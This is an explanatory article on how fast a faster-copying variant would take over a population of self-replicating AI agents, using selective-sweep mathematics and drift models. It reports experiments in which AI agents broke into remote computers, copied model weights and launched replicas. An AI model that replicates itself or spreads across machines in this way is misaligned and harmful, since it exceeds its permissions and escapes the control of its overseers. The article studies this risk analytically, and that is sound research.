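# How long a faster-copying variant takes to take over a population of self-copying AI agents

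## What is a sweep, and what must be true for one to happen among copies of an AI agent?

A selective sweep is the rise of a favorable inherited trait from a single carrier to nearly the whole of a population. The idea comes from population genetics, the mathematical study of how a population's make-up changes over generations, and biologists apply it to cases such as the spread of drug resistance among parasites. The same mathematics applies to anything that copies itself, passes its traits to its copies, and leaves more or fewer copies depending on those traits. Researchers are now testing whether AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks on a computer) can copy themselves from one machine to another. If such agents ever form a population, the mathematics of sweeps gives a first estimate of how long a faster-copying version would need to displace the rest.

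In this example, 1,000 copies of one agent run on a fixed supply of machines, so the total stays at 1,000. Of these, 999 behave identically. The other has a small inherited difference that makes it and all its descendants leave 10% more surviving copies in each round of replacement than the others do. The 10% is an illustrative assumption; nobody has measured such a figure for a population of AI agents. On average, the counts are as follows.

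| Round | Copies that carry the difference | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.26% |
| 25 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 105 | 10.5% |
| 75 | 560 | 56% |
| 100 | 932 | 93% |
| 145 | 999 | 99.9% |

After ten rounds there are still fewer than three carriers. Between rounds 50 and 100 their share of the population rises from about a tenth to more than nine tenths, and the last non-carriers take another 45 rounds to disappear. In every round the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1, so the carriers' share follows an S-shaped logistic curve over time. These figures are averages. A lone carrier cannot leave 1.1 copies, and it may well crash before copying itself.

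The 999 identical copies are the *resident*, the version that was common before anything new appeared. The other copy is a *variant*, a version of the agent with a distinguishing trait that its copies inherit. Because the trait makes it leave more surviving copies than the others do, it is a *replication-favoring variant*. A round of replacement corresponds to one *generation*, the average time from a copy's start to its replacement. *N* is the number of copies alive, and the variant's *frequency*, *p*, is its share of them. A variant reaches *fixation* when every copy carries it. The smooth curve approaches fixation but never reaches it, so it is more convenient to measure the time to *near-fixation*, when all but one copy carry the variant and p = 1 − 1/N. In the tally, that is 999 of 1,000 copies.

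The *selection coefficient*, *s*, is the size of the advantage, and papers define it in two ways. When they count generations one at a time, s usually comes from a ratio of offspring numbers: for every surviving copy that a resident leaves, a variant leaves 1 + s. By this definition, the variant in the tally has s = 0.1. When they treat time as continuous, s is the variant's growth rate per generation minus the resident's. A growth rate per generation is the natural logarithm of the number of surviving copies an agent leaves, so the same variant has s = ln 1.1, or about 0.095. The choice of definition hardly matters when the advantage is small. A variant with a growth-rate difference of exactly 0.1 would reach 999 copies after about 138 generations instead of 145. The gap is wider for large advantages, since a variant that leaves twice as many copies as the resident has s = 1 as a ratio and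 s = 0.69 as a difference. From here on, s means the difference in growth rates unless the text says that it is a ratio.

### The three conditions

Selection can drive a sweep only if the agents copy themselves, the copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and those differences affect how many surviving copies each one leaves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies similar conditions, called variation, retention and differential fitness, to AI. He argues that AI agents vary because they use different algorithms, data and computing resources, and that they retain traits because new versions can derive from old ones and AIs can learn from one another. He also argues that the more accurate, cheap or self-preserving agents are more likely to replace humans and other AIs.

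That argument can apply even if no agent ever copies itself, for example when developers adapt last year's model and customers pick the cheaper product. Agents that copy themselves are a narrower case that is easier to test.

The first condition is the easiest to meet, at least in a laboratory. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which the language model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from end to end in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes tests by Palisade Research, a security research lab, in which agents broke into a remote computer, installed software, copied over a model's weights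 (the numbers that determine its behavior) and started a replica, which then attacked further machines. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, but the test machines had weak defenses and the researchers had pointed them out to the agents.

Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so in the Palisade work the agents installed the weights of Qwen, a different model, on the target. The offspring's weights therefore did not carry whatever made the parent good at breaking in. A chain of this kind can grow very quickly and still have little inherited variation for selection to act on.

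### What copies of an agent could inherit

Even when an agent copies its own weights, computers copy files exactly, so a thousand copies of one weight file are a thousand residents. However fast they multiply, there is no variant to sweep through them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) makes this point central to its comparison of five ways language models might reproduce.

| Mode of reproduction | What the offspring inherits | Where differences come from | Outcome |
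|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | the exact weights | nowhere | replicates, cannot evolve |
| Write out a "genome" that trains a new model | a text string | errors in writing out the string | replicates, and selection improves it |
| Copy the weights and alter them at random | the weights | random changes | dies out, stops changing, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teach a new model from the parent's own output | the string and part of the parent's knowledge | errors in writing out the string | copies the string almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
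| Copy the weights and train the copy further on an inherited body of text | the weights and the text | changes to the text | untested |

Most of the experiments used tiny models, of roughly 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, which were small enough for Hintze to rebuild in every generation. In the second mode, the genome is a short computer program. Another program, which Hintze calls the box and which represents the physical environment, prompts a model to write out the genome and then runs the output. The genome trains a new model on the genome's own text, so the new model learns to write it out in turn. The model picks each character with some randomness, so it occasionally writes a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

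Hintze followed one such lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from the model in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies of their parent. The other 17 were all nonviable, since nearly any wrong character in a program breaks it. One saved its model under a misspelled file name that the box does not look for. Fatal mutations can't be passed on, so Hintze then tested inheritance by adding comments to the genome, which the computer copies but never executes. A copying error in a comment changed "ever" to "evs.", and all 20 offspring of that mutant carried the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. This shows that mutations can be inherited in this toy system.

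Random changes to the weights themselves worked badly. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, with reproduction tied to how well each model's output handled a simple game of catching blocks. The models that could still replicate went from 50% correct to an average of only 57 to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage to the copying instructions accumulated faster than selection could remove it. Twelve populations survived because, in each, a mutation had disabled the line of code that produced mutations. The models that carried it took over, since none of their offspring were defective, and without new mutations no further sweep could happen. Hintze concludes that selection tends to favor more faithful copying, and that language models, unlike organisms, can reduce their error rate to zero.

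Hintze used teaching to copy a real language model, but this takes a lot of computing time. A child of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained models available, trained on two billion tokens (word fragments) that its parent had generated. It scored above chance on standard tests by about a third as much as its parent did. The training took two to three days on a single graphics processor. Hintze estimates that making a population of 100 better copies would occupy one consumer graphics card for about four and a half years.

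But an agent also has parts other than its weights that are easy to alter: its instructions, the software that connects the model to a computer, and often a file of notes on what it has done before. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, argues that a few text files define such an agent and that it need copy only those, while it rents access to a commercial model. Mutation would then mean edits to those files, which need not be random. One commenter on the essay expected agents to work out which changes would help them and to launch copies with those changes. The essay's author was more cautious in the same discussion, saying that a replicator that can mutate and spread may still fail, and that much depends on how well the average mutant does compared with its parent.

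According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, copies of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model in Anthropic's tests read notes left by earlier copies, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation of notes. This shows that useful changes can accumulate down a line of descent, but it is not yet a sweep. If every line keeps notes and improves by the same amount, no variant gains on any other, and s between them stays at zero. Hendrycks's paper touches on the same problem when it borrows a stricter set of conditions from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who requires that offspring retain variation "without developmental bias", meaning roughly that copying should not itself push the trait in one direction. Notes that all copies can read are even less suitable as a hereditary trait, because residents gain the advantage without descending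 from the variant.

So the best candidates for a variant, as defined for the tally, are probably a change to an agent's instructions or software that its descendants keep, or a weight file that one copy has fine-tuned (trained a little further) and then passes on. Once such a variant exists, exact copying helps it because every descendant inherits the trait in full.

### Unequal numbers of surviving copies

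The third condition has been the hardest to observe, and Hintze's study has the clearest example. Hintze deliberately built a poor replicator, in which only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies, and gave its genome 48 lines that adjust the training settings, so that a mutation could change performance in small steps. A population of 100 then reproduced for 16 generations. Every model had the same amount of computation and used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. The box drew the next 100 models at random from all the offspring.

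Copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92%. All 88 working models in the last generation descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations, each of which deleted a line break and so disabled two settings. The first mutation made a model take more resources to train, which cut its offspring from 24 to 21, but 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second brought this to 21 of 25. If exact copies stand in for surviving offspring, the first mutation increased their number sixfold, which is s = 5 as a ratio and about 1.8 as a difference in growth rates. These counts are small, and the true factor could easily be larger, since a 5.5% rate would give the ancestor between one and two exact copies in 24.

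These were sweeps by inherited variants among self-copying language models, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked at all in generations 1 to 3, when the two mutations appeared, so each new variant had few working competitors. Hintze had also started from a replicator so poor that a single typo could improve it enormously. An agent that already copies itself reliably would have much less to gain.

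An earlier run shows why a favored variant should be defined by its *surviving* copies. In that run, Hintze chose parents by replication speed alone. A mutant that replicated very quickly because it barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population was extinct in generation 18. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a version that launches copies faster because it never checks whether they run.

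### Has anyone seen this outside a laboratory?

As of November 2026, no known report described a population of AI agents evolving in the wild. Demonstrations of replication establish the first of the three conditions, in settings that the experimenters prepared, but provide little evidence about the other two. Hintze's populations met all three, but they were tiny models in a sealed environment without network access, and Hintze judges that lineages of large language models competing for computing power are "still far off".

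Outside specialists mostly think even the first step is still to come. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to arrive but calls their form and consequences an open question. The article also points out that Anthropic's test network was an emulation with a trivial security hole. Earlier in 2026, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said of the Palisade result that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with locally run language models (Futurism, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models that carry their own weights from device to device "may be possible soon", once small models catch up with GLM-5.2, which they expect by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate.

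Selection under human management already exists. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, co-written by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry, separates a "breeder" scenario, in which developers decide which versions to keep, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which the versions that spread or evade constraints win out on their own. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes today's examples, such as programs that breed better prompts by repeated variation and selection, as mostly fitting the breeder scenario. In that scenario, the developer's scoring rule sets s. Evidence for the ecosystem scenario would have to include counts of at least two inherited versions of an agent, in the same population, on more than one date.

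## Where does (2/s) ln N come from?

You can estimate how fast one version of an agent is displacing another by counting both on two dates. The estimate depends only on the ratio of variants to residents, which grew by a factor of 1.1 in every round of the earlier tally. The S-shaped curve and the takeover time both follow from this steady growth.

### Two growth rates, one curve

Suppose that the variant's numbers grow exponentially at a rate a per generation, and the resident's at a rate b. If there are V₀ variants and R₀ residents at the start, then after t generations the numbers are

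V = V₀ e^(at) and R = R₀ e^(bt).

Dividing the first by the second gives the number of variants per resident:

V/R = (V₀/R₀) e^((a − b)t) = (V₀/R₀) e^(st).

Only the difference between the two growth rates, s, affects how fast the ratio of variants to residents changes. If the variant grows at a rate of 0.3 and the resident at 0.2, the ratio rises exactly as fast as it would if the variant's numbers held steady and the resident shrank at a rate of 0.1, even though the first population is growing and the second is stagnant or shrinking.

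For the same reason, the result holds on a fixed supply of machines, where nothing can grow exponentially for long. As the machines fill up, new copies are harder to start and old ones are more likely to lose their place. Both growth rates fall, but if crowding lowers them by the same amount, their difference stays the same. In *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection—I*, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1924) likewise assumes nothing about the total size of the population, and notes that selection itself may make it larger or smaller.

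The variant's share of the population is p = V/(V + R), so the ratio V/R equals p/(1 − p). These are the odds that a copy picked at random is a variant. One variant among 999 residents gives odds of 1 to 999. Taking the natural logarithm turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + st,

where p₀ is the variant's share at the start. The left-hand side is the *log-odds*. It is negative while the variant is in the minority, zero at 50%, and positive afterwards. Plotted against time, it is a straight line that climbs by s in every generation.

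The share itself changes at a less even pace. Differentiating the equation with respect to time leaves s on the right. On the left, a small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so

dp/dt = s p(1 − p).

This is the *logistic equation*. It includes the product p(1 − p) because the variant can gain share only if there are variants to make copies and residents to displace. With the same advantage of s = 0.1, a variant at 0.1% of the population gains about a hundredth of a percentage point in a generation, while a variant at 50% gains 2.5 points.

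Many accounts start from the logistic equation and work back. *The Allele Frequency Trajectory*, a tutorial on simulating sweeps, moves everything that involves p to one side and time to the other, integrates both sides, and arrives at the same straight line. Solving for p then gives the S-shaped curve:

p = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) e^(−st)).

If one of 1,000 copies carries the variant and s = 0.1, the formula gives the variant a 12.9% share of the population after 50 generations. In the first section's tally, where s was about 0.095, the variant had reached 10.5% by the same generation.

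### From the first carrier to the last resident

Since the log-odds climb at a constant speed, the time between any two frequencies, p₁ and p₂, is the distance climbed divided by the slope:

t = (1/s) × [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))].

The same formula can give s when the time is known. Suppose a variant makes up 2% of a population at one count and 10% of it 17 generations later. Its log-odds have risen by 1.69, from −3.89 to −2.20, and dividing by 17 gives s = 0.1. A third count would begin to test whether s stayed constant, because if it did, all three log-odds should fall on a straight line when plotted against time.

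For a whole sweep, the variant starts as one copy in N. Its odds are 1 to N − 1, and its log-odds are −ln(N − 1). At near-fixation, one resident remains, so the odds are N − 1 to 1 and the log-odds are +ln(N − 1). The climb from one to the other is 2 ln(N − 1), and therefore

T = (2/s) ln(N − 1) ≈ (2/s) ln N.

Replacing N − 1 with N makes almost no difference. For 1,000 copies and s = 0.1, it adds about a fiftieth of a generation.

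Genetics papers often have 2N where this formula has N. Durrett and Schweinsberg, in *Approximating Selective Sweeps*, give the duration as (2/s) ln(2N − 1) because they count chromosomes, and each of their N organisms carries two copies of every chromosome. Each agent counts only once, so using the number of agents as N in such a formula overestimates the time by (2/s) ln 2, which is about 14 generations when s = 0.1.

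The factor of 2 comes from the sweep's two halves, which take equal time. The variant first grows from one copy to half the population, and then the residents shrink from half the population to one copy. The halves take equal time because, in a population of constant size, the average copy leaves exactly one surviving copy. While the variant is rare, nearly every copy is a resident, so residents roughly replace themselves and the variant grows at a rate of about s. Once the variant is common, variants roughly replace themselves and the residents shrink at a rate of about s.

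The variant takes (1/s) ln N to reach 50% of the population. One copy would need the same time to multiply into N copies at a rate s, so it is easy to mistake this for the full takeover time. The full takeover takes longer because the variant slows down as it becomes common, since more and more of the copies it competes against are also variants.

### The sweep in a population of 1,000

If we assume N = 1,000 and s = 0.1 for illustration, as in the earlier tally, the formula gives 2 × 6.907 / 0.1, or about 138 generations. The variant passes the following milestones.

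| Share of the population | Variants | Log-odds | Generation | Generations since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | −6.91 | 0 | – |
| 1% | 10 | −4.60 | 23 | 23 |
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 69 | 46 |
| 99% | 990 | 4.60 | 115 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 | 138 | 23 |

The variant spends the first 23 generations, a sixth of the total, below 1% of the population. A random check of 100 copies at the end of that period would have more than a one in three chance of missing it. At generation 47 the variant reaches 10%, and the same check would almost certainly find it. But by then a third of the sweep is over, and the variant needs only another 22 generations to become the majority. Its log-odds have been climbing at the same speed from the start, but someone who looks only at its share will probably conclude that it has just begun to spread quickly.

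The table also shows that the takeover takes 69 generations if it ends when the variant has a majority, 115 at 99%, and 138 at all but one copy. The right endpoint depends on the question. The majority matters for how most of the agents behave, and the last few residents matter if someone hopes to recover the resident version from copies that are still running. The curve has one resident left at generation 138 and a tenth of one 23 generations later. By then the resident is probably gone, and chance decides when the last copy disappears.

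The variant's starting share affects the sweep time in the same way. If someone launches ten copies at once in a population totaling 1,000, the sweep starts at 1% and skips the first 23 generations.

### Why the advantage matters more than the size

The takeover time depends on the logarithm of N because the ratio of variants to residents doubles at a fixed interval. At s = 0.1, it doubles every 6.9 generations (ln 2 divided by s). In a population of 1,000, the ratio must double about twenty times to go from 1:999 to 999:1, ten times to reach equal numbers and ten more to leave a single resident. That takes about 138 generations.

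A population of a million would need about forty doublings, so a thousandfold increase in size only doubles the time, to 276 generations. Each tenfold increase in N adds 46 generations. Population size has so little effect that Durrett and Schweinsberg's *A coalescent model for the effect of advantageous mutations on the genealogy* treats a sweep as almost instantaneous compared with the time chance alone takes to change a large population, which is proportional to N.

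The advantage s, by contrast, sets how long each doubling takes. If s falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the variant still needs twenty doublings, but each takes about 14 generations instead of 7, and the whole sweep takes 276. In the tutorial's example of 20,000 gene copies, a sweep takes about 2,000 generations at s = 0.01 and about 400 at s = 0.05.

An error in s therefore changes the estimate much more than an error in N. Suppose someone assumes that N is 1,000 and s is 0.1, which gives a sweep of 138 generations. If N is really 10,000, the sweep takes 184 generations, a third longer. If instead s is really 0.01, it takes 1,381 generations, ten times as long. For AI agents, s is also harder to measure, because estimating it means following two versions over time, while copies can be counted at one moment, though that is difficult too.

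The gap between reaching 99% and near-fixation also grows with population size. The variant takes roughly (1/s) ln N generations to reach a majority and roughly (1/s)(ln N + 4.6) to reach 99%, while near-fixation takes (2/s) ln N. With a million copies and s = 0.1, these times are 138, 184 and 276 generations. A third of the sweep is therefore spent removing the last 1% of residents, which number 10,000 when the variant reaches 99%. In a large population, the near-fixation time can thus be a poor guide to when a takeover would matter in practice.

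### Where the result comes from

The mathematics dates to a 1924 paper by Haldane, which set out to show that natural selection could change a species fast enough to explain the known facts of evolution. The simplest system of inheritance it covers, in which parents do not mix their genes, resembles the copying of agents. The other type survives at 1 − k times the rate of the favored type, so the ratio of favored to other grows by a factor of 1/(1 − k) in each generation. Haldane derived the symmetrical S-shaped curve from this and found that, for small k, the time for any given change is inversely proportional to k.

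Haldane calculated that a type with an advantage of one in a thousand takes 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99% of a population. The log-odds formula with s = 0.001 gives 9,190. The same change takes 16,582 generations for a dominant or recessive gene in a population that mates at random. The formula for copying agents describes the fastest of the systems that Haldane considered.

N does not appear in Haldane's calculation because he treated the population as infinite and measured the time a variant takes to go from one percentage of it to another. He therefore did not need to work out how long a variant takes to spread from a single carrier.

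Haldane also ran the calculation backwards, finding the strength of selection from the time a change took. The dark form of the peppered moth first appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had completely replaced the light form there before 1901. He assumed that dark moths were at most 1% of the population in 1848 and at least 99% in 1898, with one generation a year. This gave k of at least 0.332, meaning at least three dark moths must have survived for every two light ones. The 50% advantage is larger than the log-odds line would give because the dark form is a dominant trait in a sexual species. If moths copied themselves as agents do, an s of about 0.18 would have been enough, an advantage of about 20% in surviving offspring.

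In *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics* (1964), Haldane recalled that biologists were used to thinking of advantages of 1% or less, and that nobody took his estimate seriously until 1957. By 1964, fieldwork in one smoke-blackened wood had suggested that dark moths there were at least twice as fit as light ones. Haldane also listed the simplifications behind his calculations, including an infinite population, non-overlapping generations, and selection of constant strength. He conceded that the strength of selection always varies from year to year and place to place, which makes the mathematics much harder.

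Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, studied a single sweep starting from one mutant. They found that neutral genes close to a favorable one on the same chromosome can rise with it. They define s through a ratio of offspring numbers, so the exact time for a sweep is 2 ln(N − 1) / ln(1 + s), which gives the 145 generations of the earlier tally. In one case, their integral grew without limit as the frequency approached 100%, so they stopped it at 1 − p₀, as far below 100% as the mutant's starting frequency, p₀, was above zero. That endpoint produces the second half of the factor of 2.

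In animals and plants, the shuffling of genes between chromosomes limits how much other DNA spreads with a favorable gene. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, notes that bacterial geneticists had already described an equivalent process in 1951, under the name "periodic selection", in cultures where no such shuffling took place. Agents that copy themselves whole are more like those bacteria than like animals or plants. If a variant took over because it launched copies faster, everything else in its files would spread with it, including instructions that had no effect on its replication.

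Later work treated the curve as an approximation. In *The "hitchhiking Effect" Revisited* (1989), Kaplan, Hudson and Langley divided a sweep into three stages. They used the logistic equation only for the middle stage, and a random process for the first, when variants are few, and the last, when residents are few. In 1992 Stephan, Wiehe and Lenz dropped the random stages and used the logistic equation throughout, which made the analysis much simpler and became popular in simulation studies. Durrett and Schweinsberg give the duration of a sweep in this version as (2/s) ln(2N − 1).

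They state it while criticizing the model. In their simulations, surviving variants initially rise faster than the logistic curve, because variants that start slowly usually die out. *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (Eriksson, Fernström and colleagues, 2007) shows the same mismatch in a plot of four simulated sweeps against the curve, with s = 0.01 and a population of 10,000. Both comparisons leave out variants that died out while still rare, as most new variants do.

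## What does chance do to the estimate?

The logistic curve leaves out *drift*, the random change in a variant's share that depends on which copies happen to survive and reproduce. In a population of 1,000 with s = 0.1, drift eliminates about ten in eleven new variants. A variant that survives takes over in about 104 generations on average, compared with 138 under the logistic formula.

### Why a favored variant usually dies out

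In the Moran model (1958), N copies run on N machines and are replaced one at a time. Whenever an agent copies itself, the new copy takes the machine of a copy picked at random, and that copy stops. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which a resident copies itself once per generation on average and a variant 1 + s times. While the variant is rare, residents do almost all the copying, so each variant copy loses its machine about once per generation. The variant's growth rate is therefore (1 + s) − 1 = s, the same as before.

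A lone variant will either copy itself or lose its machine. Copying comes first with probability (1 + s)/(2 + s), and the loss comes first with probability 1/(2 + s), which is 48% when s = 0.1. Let q be the probability that the variant's whole line of descent dies out. If the variant loses its machine first, the line has ended. If it copies itself first, there are two variants, each of which starts a line that dies out with probability q, so both lines die out with probability q². Therefore

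q = 1/(2 + s) + q²(1 + s)/(2 + s).

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/(1 + s), and the second is the correct one whenever the variant has an advantage. The survival probability is what remains:

1 − q = s/(1 + s).

For s = 0.1, the probability of takeover is 1/11, or 9.1%. A variant with no advantage would have a 0.1% chance of taking over a population of 1,000, so the advantage makes takeover about 90 times as likely, though the variant still usually fails.

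Most lines that die out do so early. Boenkost and colleagues use the formula s/(1 + s − e^(−st)) for the chance that a line still has a living copy after t generations. Out of 1,000 separate variants with s = 0.1, about 488 have died out after one generation, 797 after five and 863 after ten. About 46 more die out later.

A line with k copies dies out only if the descendants of every copy die out. The probability of this is 1/(1 + s)^k, which falls quickly as k grows.

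| Copies of the variant | Chance of dying out (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.9% |

A variant reaches *establishment* once it has enough copies that drift will almost certainly not eliminate it, but there is no sharp threshold. *Investigating the Consequences of Interference between Multiple CD8+ T Cell Escape Mutations*, a study of how HIV evades immune cells, uses the common convention of 1/s copies. With s = 0.1 that is ten copies, and in the Moran model a variant that reaches ten copies still dies out almost 40% of the time. Boenkost and colleagues use a stricter cutoff of (ln N)/s copies, which is 69 in a population of 1,000 and leaves about a 0.14% chance of extinction.

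Launching ten copies of a variant at once, instead of one, raises its chance of taking over from 9% to 61%. If variants arise one at a time, an average of eleven must arise before one survives, and the wait for that one adds to the time the sweep takes.

### Why survivors get ahead of the curve

While a variant is rare, the logistic curve follows the average over all variants, including those that die out. That average is e^(st) copies after t generations. When s = 0.1, only one line in eleven survives in the long run, so the surviving lines must average eleven times as many copies as the curve shows. A successful variant therefore grows as if it had started from (1 + s)/s copies, or about 1/s when s is small. Boenkost and colleagues credit this observation to a 1998 paper by the geneticist Nick Barton.

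The effect is strongest at the beginning. The curve takes 6.9 generations to go from one copy to two, but a variant that eventually takes over spends, on average, only about one generation in total as a lone copy.

The survivors also vary widely in size. After ten generations, the surviving lines average 20 copies, while the curve has reached 2.7. A tenth of them have one or two copies, and another tenth have 46 or more.

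This unevenness affects the average time to reach a majority, because time depends on the logarithm of the head start. A line with ten times the average head start saves 23 generations, and a line with a tenth of it loses 23, but lines far below the average are much more common than lines far above it. Head starts follow an exponential distribution, and for such a distribution the average logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average by 0.577, a number known as Euler's constant. The average time to a majority is therefore

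(1/s)(ln N − ln(1/s) + 0.577) = (1/s)(ln(Ns) + 0.577).

With N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, this gives 52 generations, compared with 69 on the logistic curve.

### Why the last residents disappear early

The end of the sweep closely resembles the beginning, except that the residents are now the rare version. Suppose ten are left in a population of 1,000. Over the next generation they will make about ten new copies and lose about eleven machines. On average their number falls by one, but chance typically shifts the result by four or five copies in either direction. A short run of bad luck can remove them all permanently.

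The logistic curve again shows an average that few real populations match. When the curve reaches one remaining resident, about 91% of populations have already lost all their residents. The average is still one because the other 9% average about eleven residents.

The second half of the sweep therefore also takes (1/s)(ln(Ns) + 0.577) generations on average, and the whole sweep takes

T ≈ (2/s)(ln(Ns) + 0.577).

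For N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, this is 20 × (4.605 + 0.577), or 103.6 generations. This is the time until no residents are left, whereas the logistic formula's 138 generations end with one resident still running.

Eriksson and colleagues derive this formula from an exact one. They work with a slightly different Moran model, in which a variant that is about to lose its machine to a resident keeps it with probability s. In that version a lone variant survives with probability s, or 10% here, instead of s/(1 + s). The average time that a successful sweep spends with exactly k variants is

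N(1 − ω^k)(1 − ω^(N−k)) / (k(N − k)s(1 − ω^N)), where ω = 1 − s.

Adding this up for every k from 1 to N − 1 gives 103.5 generations, so the short formula is a close approximation. If variants copy faster instead of holding on to their machines, as in the model of Boenkost and colleagues, the mean is about 102 generations.

The exact formula also shows how long each part of a sweep takes. Boenkost and colleagues divide a sweep into five phases, with boundaries that depend on N and s. For N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the phases compare as follows.

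| Phase | Range | Generations on the logistic curve | Mean generations with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variant survives its early days | 1 to 69 variants | 43 | 26 |
| The variant multiplies | 70 to 379 variants | 21 | 21 |
| Both versions are common | 380 to 620 variants | 10 | 10 |
| The residents dwindle | 379 to 70 residents | 21 | 21 |
| The last residents disappear | 69 or fewer residents | 43 | 26 |

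The logistic curve is accurate in the middle three phases, and all of its error comes from the first and last. Boenkost and colleagues prove that these two phases take up a share of the sweep that shrinks to zero as N grows to infinity, but at N = 1,000 they still take up half of the sweep.

By the time the variant has a 10% share, the uncertain early phase is over. From there, the logistic curve gives 91 more generations to near-fixation, but the average is about 74 when drift at the end of the sweep is included.

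### Replacing everyone at once

Many results in population genetics come from the Wright-Fisher model, which replaces the whole population in every generation. Each of the N new copies picks its parent at random from the old ones, with a slight preference for variants. *fixation of new alleles*, a page on a classic result by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, gives a formula for this model. When each organism carries one copy of the gene, a lone variant takes over with probability

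(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For s = 0.1 and N = 1,000 this is 18%, about twice the figure for the Moran model.

The models differ because luck plays a larger part in the Moran model, where the number of copies an agent makes depends on how long it happens to keep its machine. With an average of one copy per agent, the variance in that number is 2. In the Wright-Fisher model every agent lasts exactly one generation, and the variance is 1. For small s, the survival probability is about 2s divided by the variance, or s in the Moran model and 2s in the Wright-Fisher model.

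A variant that needs less luck to survive also has a smaller head start when it does. In the Wright-Fisher model, a successful variant grows as if it had started from 1/(2s) copies, or five when s = 0.1. The average duration becomes

T ≈ (2/s)(ln(2Ns) + 0.577),

which is 118 generations in the example, 14 more than in the Moran model. This follows from a result in Ewing, Hermisson and colleagues (2010), in *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance*, after converting it from organisms that carry two copies of each gene.

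Agents that start and stop at different times are closer to the Moran model, and a fleet whose operator restarts every copy on a schedule is closer to the Wright-Fisher model. Neither fits agents that copy themselves in bursts, where most leave no copies and a few leave dozens. The variance in copies per agent would then be far above 2, so a favored variant would die out more often and rise faster when it survived. Boenkost and colleagues conjecture that their result carries over to models with other variances once the timescale is adjusted.

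### How much one sweep can differ from the average

The head start that makes successful sweeps faster on average also makes them unequal. The logarithm of an exponentially distributed quantity has a standard deviation of π/√6, or 1.28, so the time to a majority has a standard deviation of about 1.28/s. The last residents add an independent delay of the same size. Together they give a standard deviation of

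π/(√3 s) ≈ 1.8/s,

or 18 generations when s = 0.1.

Hathcock and Strogatz (2018), in *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, derived the distribution of sweep times for a Moran model in which any copy can replace any other. In a large population, the sweep time behaves like the sum of two random delays, one at the start of the sweep and one at the end. Each delay follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the slow side. They explain this with the coupon collector's problem, in which a person buying random coupons waits longest for the last few because most purchases are duplicates. Similarly, variants near the end of a sweep mostly replace one another. The theory closely matched simulations of a million sweeps in a population of 5,000 with variants that copy 1.1 times as fast as residents, and another million with variants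 that copy five times as fast.

In the example with N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, two such delays mean that 90% of successful sweeps take between about 78 and 137 generations. The logistic estimate of 138 generations is therefore longer than about 95% of successful sweeps.

The standard deviation does not depend on N. In a population of a million with the same s, the average sweep lasts 242 generations and the standard deviation is still 18. As a share of the average, it falls from about 18% to 7.5%, because the average grows with ln N. Charlesworth (2020), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, finds that sweep times can vary substantially even in very large populations, where drift is commonly thought not to matter.

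Charlesworth's method for calculating the average is easy to reuse. According to a blogger's reading notes on the paper (senecio7, 2020, *fixation time*), it treats a new variant as if it had no advantage at first. The average share over all such variants, including those that die out, then stays at its starting value, and dividing it by the survival probability gives the average share of the survivors. From there the variant follows the smooth curve until the residents are rare enough for chance to matter again. In the Wright-Fisher example with N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the smooth part runs from five copies of the variant to five remaining residents and takes 106 of the 118 generations.

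Charlesworth reports that the formulas agree well with simulations for most combinations of values. senecio7 mentions sizeable errors only in a case where the favored type was 2.25 times as fit as the original in a population of 1,000. The formulas are unreliable for an advantage that large, and also for the sixfold increase in exact copies that Hintze saw from a single mutation.

### When the advantage is too small for the population

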